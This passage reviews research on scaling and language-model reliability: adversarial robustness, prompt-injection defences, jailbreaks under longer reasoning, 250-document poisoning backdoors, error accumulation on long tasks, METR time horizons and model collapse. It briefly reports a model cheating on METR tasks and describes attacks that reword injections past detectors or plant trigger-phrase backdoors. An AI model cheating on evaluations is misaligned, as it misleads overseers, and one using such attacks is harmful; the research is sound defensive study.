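The Go experiments show that a highly capable program can still have a glaring weakness, but they did not vary the size of the network while keeping everything else the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came much closer to this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, where they tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

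Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because these show clearly whether an attack has worked. The researchers searched for a short string that changed the model's answer when added to the input. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

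Without defensive training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the main attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen models gave similarly mixed results, with smaller differences between sizes.

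Size helped more consistently in a test of whether Qwen models would still refuse harmful requests under attack. All of these models had had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suggest the larger ones had learned more from it.

That fits their results on adversarial training, the standard defence, in which developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data and repeat. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computation in total because each round required more.

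Larger models were also better at resisting attacks slightly different from those in training. When the researchers moved the added string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their resistance on the spam task, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. With the string at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. These results give the scaling view some support, and more than the Go results do.

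### What each side has to spend

Attackers and defenders both get better results when they use more computation. A chart of either side's results alone can be misleading, because a defence that improves quickly still loses ground if attacks improve faster. The important measure is how much more computation an attacker needs to cancel a given increase in the defender's computation.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), rise roughly as a power of the attacker's computation A. If we assume for simplicity that defensive training with computation D divides those odds by a power of D, then

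p/(1 − p) = c × A^a / D^d,

where c is a constant and a and d show how steeply the odds respond to each side's spending. To keep the odds the same when D increases, the attacker has to increase A in proportion to D^(d/a). The exponent d/a is the exchange rate.

If a is 1 and d is 0.5, an attacker needs only ten times as much computation to offset a hundredfold increase in the defender's. If both sides double their computation, the attacker's odds rise by about 41%. If a is 4 and d is 2, the attacker still needs only a tenfold increase to offset the defender's hundredfold one, because d/a is still 0.5. This is true even though the defence is four times as steep, which would make a chart of falling attack success look far more impressive.

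Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. The attacker's requirement grew even more slowly when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The starting point matters as well as the exponent. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with ten times the computation of one such attack cut that to under 10%. The developer does this training once, while the attacker has to spend computation on every input, so the developer can be well protected for some time even though added computation helps the attacker more.

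After a given amount of defensive training, larger models also took more compute to attack successfully, which shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continues, defence would eventually take less compute than attack. This is the study's most hopeful result for the scaling view, but it is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, mainly on simple classification tasks. Part of the shift may also arise because each step of an attack takes more compute on a larger model.

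### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In Howe's experiments, the defender mostly trained against the same kind of attack it later faced. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model together, so each had to keep adapting to the other, and then tested the defender against other automated attacks. For a Qwen model, the success rates of two attacks that write readable prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. An attack that uses the model's weights to find a disruptive string still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Even a 7.2% success rate is high if an attacker can try repeatedly.

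The problem is more serious for agents, which read web pages and emails and then act on what they find. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. Many defences try to detect the malicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests these defences with an automated attacker that keeps rewording its instructions until they get past the detector. Developers could train the detector on the reworded versions, but the attacker would then run the same process again, much as the new adversaries did against KataGo.

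The defences that worked best in this test limit where an agent can get the details of each action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an email assistant might accept a recipient's address only from the user's request, so an address hidden in a web page would have no effect even if the model tried to use it. *AutoDojo* ran each test only once, so small differences between defences may not mean much. But the best protection came from the system around the model, which developers can add to a model of any size.

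### Longer reasoning as a defence

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) notes that much larger models have brought only limited gains in robustness. In one comparison it cites, models with more pretraining computation did worse on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Scaling has worked better when combined with adversarial training. The paper also cites an image classifier with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on some five billion examples, that kept 71% accuracy under one standard attack, compared with 84% on ordinary pictures.

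Their own experiments instead varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, leaving the models' weights unchanged. Longer reasoning worked very well when the correct behaviour was clear. In one test, the model had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that an attacker controlled, and the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most versions of a test in which a web page contained planted instructions. The models had no special training against these attacks.

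Longer reasoning made little difference when an attacker could reword a harmful request. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the models, because the attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information that the rules allowed. That explanation is reasonable, but a model still can't reason its way to the right answer if its rules don't specify what that is.

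Human testers found o1-preview moderately harder to attack when it reasoned more. Forty people, who didn't know how much reasoning the model was doing, tried to make it break its rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with no clear trend among the three levels in between. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, but success rates at the top three levels were almost the same.

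Zaremba's team found an attack that removed much of o1-mini's protection by shortening its reasoning. Longer reasoning can also make a model less safe. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning made smaller open models, such as Qwen3, more robust when attackers could not see the reasoning, but found that it consistently made them less robust when attackers could. One possible reason is that a longer text has more chances to reveal something harmful. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a 1,000-token text would have about a 10% chance of revealing something harmful, and a 10,000-token text about a 63% chance.

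*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) helps explain why extra computation works in some cases and not others. In its tests, more reasoning gave a model that answers questions about images little protection against altered pictures. The same extra reasoning helped significantly after researchers had made the model's image processing more robust. Reasoning seems to build on existing robustness. A model that knows it should ignore a passage can use the extra time to apply that rule, but if it has misread a picture, it reasons from the wrong starting point. KataGo's search probably has the same limitation, since it relies on a network that misjudges the ring.

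### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker can also act before a model exists, by planting documents where a developer will collect training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger models are no better protected, even though developers train them on more text, which dilutes the planted documents. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

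Researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Here, the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 created the backdoor at every model size.

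Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, a 0.1% share would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In the main experiment, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have made up for the dilution of the poisoned examples. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack remained about as effective. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters hardly changed how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

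The largest model in the study is small by 2026 standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. More complex backdoors might need more documents. Still, across the model sizes tested, scaling up made the attack easier in practice, because an attacker needed the same number of documents and had more text to hide them in.

The damage may not be permanent. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. Earlier studies disagree about this. One that added backdoors after pretraining found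 them more likely to persist in larger models.

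## Reasoning models on puzzles that grow longer

A language model can fail because a problem gets longer, even when no one is attacking it. The best-known evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models similar to OpenAI's o1 on four puzzles of adjustable size.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n checkers in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.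 A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network. On the smallest puzzles, the models did as well or better without reasoning, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest, accuracy was close to zero either way. With the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine.

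The models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but only until accuracy was about to collapse. After that point they wrote less, even though they were usually far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on what longer reasoning can achieve.

### Objections and re-tests

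*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the tests were at fault. Its strongest objection is that the researchers scored models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs, although the puzzle has no solution at those sizes when the boat holds three. The researchers have since dropped those sizes, pointing out that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

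Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It also had little trouble with boats that held two, the setting in which the Apple team's models had failed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The collapse on River Crossing is therefore weak evidence that models fail because puzzles get longer.

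The second objection, that models ran out of room to write, looks weak. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, but a 13-disk solution doesn't. Accuracy collapsed well before 13 disks. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, and perhaps some of the drop in reasoning, but not the wrong moves. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth without end.

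Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that they meant to test the reasoning itself. A model that can write the program knows the method, and the program is enough for most practical purposes, but the model may still be unable to work through the moves itself.

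The Apple team had tested this by putting a solution procedure in the prompt, which did not noticeably delay the collapse. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models failed at carrying out the steps, not at finding them. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker because the procedure there was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution.

### How small errors add up to a cliff

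If a model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects a mistake, then its chance of getting all n moves right is pⁿ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size will succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, though the model is no worse at any single move. Progress looks just as sudden, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per move takes the ten-disk puzzle from almost never solved to solved about a third of the time. All-or-nothing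 scoring exaggerated some of the jumps in the dispute over emergent abilities in much the same way.

However, the Apple results don't fit errors that are independent and equally likely at every puzzle size. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of all attempts had failed by move 45, a constant accuracy would be about 98.5% per move, and a model would solve the 31-move puzzle only 62% of the time. Claude solved it almost every time. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Randomness in how models choose tokens didn't cause the collapse either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token.

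Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better description. They suggest that a model reading a long run of similar tokens gives slightly too much or too little attention to each. These small errors tend to push in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

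1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 30 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at 100 steps were still 63%, it would be 87% at 30 steps and 40% at 200. With r at 0.0001, accuracy falls more slowly at first and then faster than it would with independent errors, which is closer to what people mean by a collapse.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. One task was a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with the disks relabelled at random and a simple rule for choosing each move. To find which disk to move at step 12, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the decline without assuming any failure of reasoning. But a good fit doesn't prove the proposed cause, and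 a version in which the errors don't push in the same direction fitted about as well.

The same work shows that a better prompt can reduce such errors without a larger or more capable model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much worse than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro at multiplying long numbers. When prompted to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, Flash did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

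### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) base an argument for scaling on the assumption that errors at each step are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long, so scaling may still bring large practical gains when accuracy on short questions barely rises.

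To test this, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Without reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer in both families they tested, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), with no sign that the benefit was shrinking. This is good evidence for the scaling view, because a larger store of knowledge can't explain the improvement.

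Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, although the formula assumes it doesn't. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written and varied the share that were wrong. They then measured whether the model added correctly at turn 100, even if the total it started from was wrong. With an entirely correct history, small models still got worse over time, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy at every size, and a larger share of errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and more mistakes are a likely continuation of a history full of them.

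Increasing model size therefore solved the problem of long histories, but models still made more mistakes when the history contained errors. With explicit reasoning, the Qwen3 models avoided this self-conditioning and stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or because the test removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

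This is recovery in a limited sense, because the reasoning models stopped earlier errors from causing new ones, but the test didn't require them to notice that the total was wrong and correct it. Their weights never changed, so a fresh conversation would also have removed the effect. Showing a model only the last few turns helped for the same reason, though this works only when those turns contain everything it needs.

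*LEAD* (2026) includes a test on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in which the model sees only the current position and produces one move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built for tasks as long as the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Single models usually failed beyond five or six disks. If its errors were independent, a single model would need 99.99993% accuracy per move to have a 50% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle.

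Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A majority vote over several short answers helped far less than one longer chain of reasoning.

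### Long tasks in 2026

Models have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That trend would be hard to reconcile with a general collapse on long problems.

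Succeeding half the time is a low standard for reliability, however. If errors were independent and equally likely in every hour of work, a model that succeeds on 50% of 40-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of tasks lasting about 35 minutes. Real tasks don't follow this rule exactly. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

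The trend is also more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of estimating human working times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in that suite took people 16 hours or more, so the November update added longer ones.

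The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. The gap seems large in everyday work too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Differences in how each source defines a task and a success may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

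Errors still come in clusters when agents do realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference must come from difficult stretches, where several steps in a row are likely to go wrong anyway. Sinha's experiment avoided that problem by planting the errors, but it used a much simpler task.

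An agent can also go wrong by relying on its own earlier errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter in an early database query can distort every later calculation, producing a report that is consistent but wrong. Each later step may be correct given the earlier ones, so the agent has to recheck results it has already accepted as well as reason carefully about the next step.

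More capable models may not find it easier to correct their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, finds that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of a test. It also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, which are harder for them to find. If so, larger models would go wrong less often but recover from a smaller share of their mistakes. The Qwen3 results don't settle this, because a wrong number in a running total is a very shallow error.

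## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next when developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the resulting decline model collapse and said it causes "irreversible defects". In the early stage, models lose information about rare cases in the data. Later, their output looks little like the original data and is often much less varied.

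### How rare cases disappear

Collapse can happen even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, because each one trains on a finite sample. Suppose a category makes up 1% of the original data and the first model trains on 100 examples. The chance that none of them belongs to the category is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the first model would never produce the category, so a second model trained only on the first one's output could not learn it.

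If the rare category does appear in the sample, its share can rise or fall, and the next generation can lose it. Eventually only one category is left, with a 1% chance that it is the rare one. Real models add further errors because their networks can't represent every pattern and their training is imperfect.

More data protects some rare cases but not all. With a million examples, a 1% category is practically certain to survive the first generation, but a category that makes up one millionth of the data has the same 37% chance of vanishing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the number of generations before everything collapses into one category grows in proportion to the sample size. They estimate that, with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing this collapse. Total collapse is therefore less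 of a concern, but the rarest cases can still disappear in the first generation.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its average perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The researchers trained the next generation on this dataset and repeated the process for later generations.

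When the models trained without any of the original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, an increase of 40% or 0.34 nats, since Schaeffer and colleagues read a chart in the preprint as showing perplexity settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance worsened only slightly. The damage is easier to see in the text the models produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

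The model generated text using beam search, which may have made matters worse because it favours highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual wording. The researchers penalised repetition to test whether repeated phrases were to blame, but this doubled the perplexity. Later generations of the model also produced text that the first would never have written, so they were adding errors as well as losing rare cases.

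Whether a model trained on the output of earlier models has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, and some of the definitions conflict. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had become worse, while others said the model had avoided collapse because the error had levelled off.

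### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Shumailov's more damaging experiment discarded all the original text after the first generation, which no developer has to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding each generation's output to everything that came before. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories. When they replaced the data, the loss rose with each generation at every model size. When they let the data accumulate, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

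The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the researchers tried replacing the data with equally large sets of purely synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which shows that both keeping the old data and having more data matter. Replay in fine-tuning also works because it keeps old data.

Their proof for linear models explains the difference. In the simplest case, a model estimates a single number by averaging its training data. Each model then generates a new batch of data by adding random error to its estimate. If the next model trains only on that batch, the batch's average error is added to the error already in the estimate, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times the first model's.

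If the data accumulate, the i-th model averages i batches. The first i − 1 batches average to the previous estimate, and the newest batch is centred on that estimate too. If the newest batch's average misses the estimate by e, the overall average shifts by only e/i. The i-th model therefore adds 1/i² as much to the expected squared error as the first model did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total stays within about 1.64 times the first model's expected squared error.

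| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced with a growing synthetic set | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

By the hundredth generation, the original data make up only 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error is 63% higher than at the start. In the example with the rare category, a case in the first sample stays in the data permanently because the data accumulate, although its share of the data may shrink.

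*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when error stays bounded, a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and generated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. An image generator that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on faces slowly deteriorated even with accumulation, and apparently stopped producing details such as glasses. The proof that error stays bounded also assumes that every generation adds the same amount of data. Training on all the accumulated data becomes more expensive with each generation, so a developer might use only a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the loss seems to stabilise in that case too, but that no one had proved it.

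### When a larger model suffers more

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion by using a stricter test. They asked whether a model trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving as the dataset grows. In their linear model, the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and the error on real data is approximately

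σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² measures the noise in the answers, d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples and p the synthetic share. The average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the true ones is c². More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c².

According to the paper's summary, a synthetic share of just 1% can cause collapse in this sense. That is true, but the added error is tiny because it is proportional to p². If σ² is 1 and c² is 0.5, a share of one half adds 0.125 to the error, while a share of 1% adds 0.00005. The ordinary error would fall to 0.00005 only with 20,000 examples for every input. The result is also consistent with the proof for accumulated data. In that proof, larger batches make the models that generate the synthetic data more accurate, whereas here the rule that generates it stays equally wrong however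 much data it produces.

Dohmatob and colleagues studied model size by turning the inputs into m fixed random features and training only the m weights that combine them. The interpolation threshold is where m equals the number of training examples. At about that size, a model has just enough weights to fit every example exactly, including the mistakes, and its error on new data rises sharply.

Below the threshold, if synthetic data differs substantially from real data, the same share of it harms larger models more than smaller ones, presumably because larger models can copy the wrong rule more closely. Above the threshold, it can harm larger models less, though it still does some harm. In a simulation with 500 examples, large models generally did best when the synthetic data was good and medium-sized models did best when it was poor, while very small models never did best.

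The test on language models is much weaker evidence about size. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters on children's stories written by a model of the smallest size. The larger models had a lower loss with fewer than 10 billion training tokens and a higher loss with more than 30 billion, which the researchers consider consistent with their theory. But the models trained only on synthetic data, so the test doesn't show what happens when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and the rest is real. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the smallest. And at 10 billion tokens, all three already had about 50 or more tokens per parameter, so the crossover doesn't match a simple comparison of parameter and token counts.

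The theory is a poor guide to how much training on earlier models' output would harm a large language model, because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples and real networks learn their own features. If simply comparing the number of tokens with the number of parameters did work, current language models would be on the side of the threshold where greater size makes results worse, since developers train them on far more tokens than they have parameters.

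### Synthetic text in pretraining

A larger study reports more favourable results for synthetic data, with a similar warning about size. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages or composing new textbooks.

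Replacing a third of the web text with rephrased pages let models reach the same loss five to ten times faster when data was plentiful. Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. The researchers say the textbook results show patterns predicted by theories of model collapse, but the effect depends on the mixture. When textbooks made up a third of the data, a one-billion-parameter model outperformed one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens.

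The benefits may be smaller for developers who already clean their data, because the web text in this comparison was unfiltered. Rephrasing also keeps much of the original page's content, so it is closer to editing real data than to replacing it. The study covers only one generation of synthetic text, so it can't show whether damage would build up over several generations.

Kang and colleagues found that a high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models. With more data, a two-thirds share of rephrased pages was slightly better than one third, but with larger models it was slightly worse. Synthetic text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no better for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and was sometimes worse.

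### Checking the output before training on it

Developers can also discard bad output before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than the full unchecked set, and sometimes better than a full human-written dataset. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025), a small study, reports that a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters got better at summarising when each round of training used only selected outputs from the model. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works similarly, because it favours the model's successful attempts.

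Checking synthetic data helps because it can add information that the model lacks, such as whether a program runs, but the checker can also add its own mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that the effect depends on how biased the checker is, how strictly it selects and how much synthetic data there is.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) retrained code models from four families on their own programs. After five rounds, every model scored below its starting point on two programming tests. Filtering the programs, with outside checks or the models' own reviews, changed how far the scores fell, but neither method consistently kept them at the original level. This may be because a filter can remove bad programs but can't add the unusual ones that a model has stopped writing.

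### Machine text on the web

Developers may also train on synthetic text without meaning to. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed over 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

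*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of AI writing on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages entirely in English. Both teams used the same detector, but Visokay's team added a second one for English and corrected for both detectors' errors. The share among newly published articles may have stopped growing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that it has stayed at around half since early 2025.

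These figures describe the web, not the data developers train on. Most of the growth came from sites that few others link to, which developers can leave out, but their filters aren't perfect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of nonsense in FineWeb, a public training dataset, from a program designed to trap web crawlers. A language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers reproduced the filtering, only about 3% of such pages got through, but fluent text from a modern language model would presumably be much harder to catch.

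There is little evidence so far that training on the output of earlier models has harmed a released model. The best models kept improving as machine-generated text spread across the web, although average scores could easily miss the loss of rare facts or unusual styles. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, expect no catastrophic rise in average loss but expect models to lose some rare material. According to Politis' *The Growing Problem with AI Mistakes*, Shumailov has become less pessimistic but still thinks collapse is "unlikely to solve itself".

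### What only the original data can restore

The defects are irreversible only for someone who has nothing but the later models and their output. In the example with 100 samples, putting a single real case back into the data would let the next model learn the missing category again. A developer who has kept the original text, or a checkpoint of the first model, can restart from either. A larger network can't recover the missing cases by itself, because they are no longer in its training data.

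The problem is largely solved for text written before 2022, because Common Crawl and the leading developers already have copies. But those copies contain nothing about later events, discoveries or changes in language. Models can only learn about those from new human text, or from new measurements and tests that don't depend on earlier models. New human text is still available, and some parts of the web contain much less machine writing than others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 6% of American government and university pages, compared with almost 30% of pages on .com sites.

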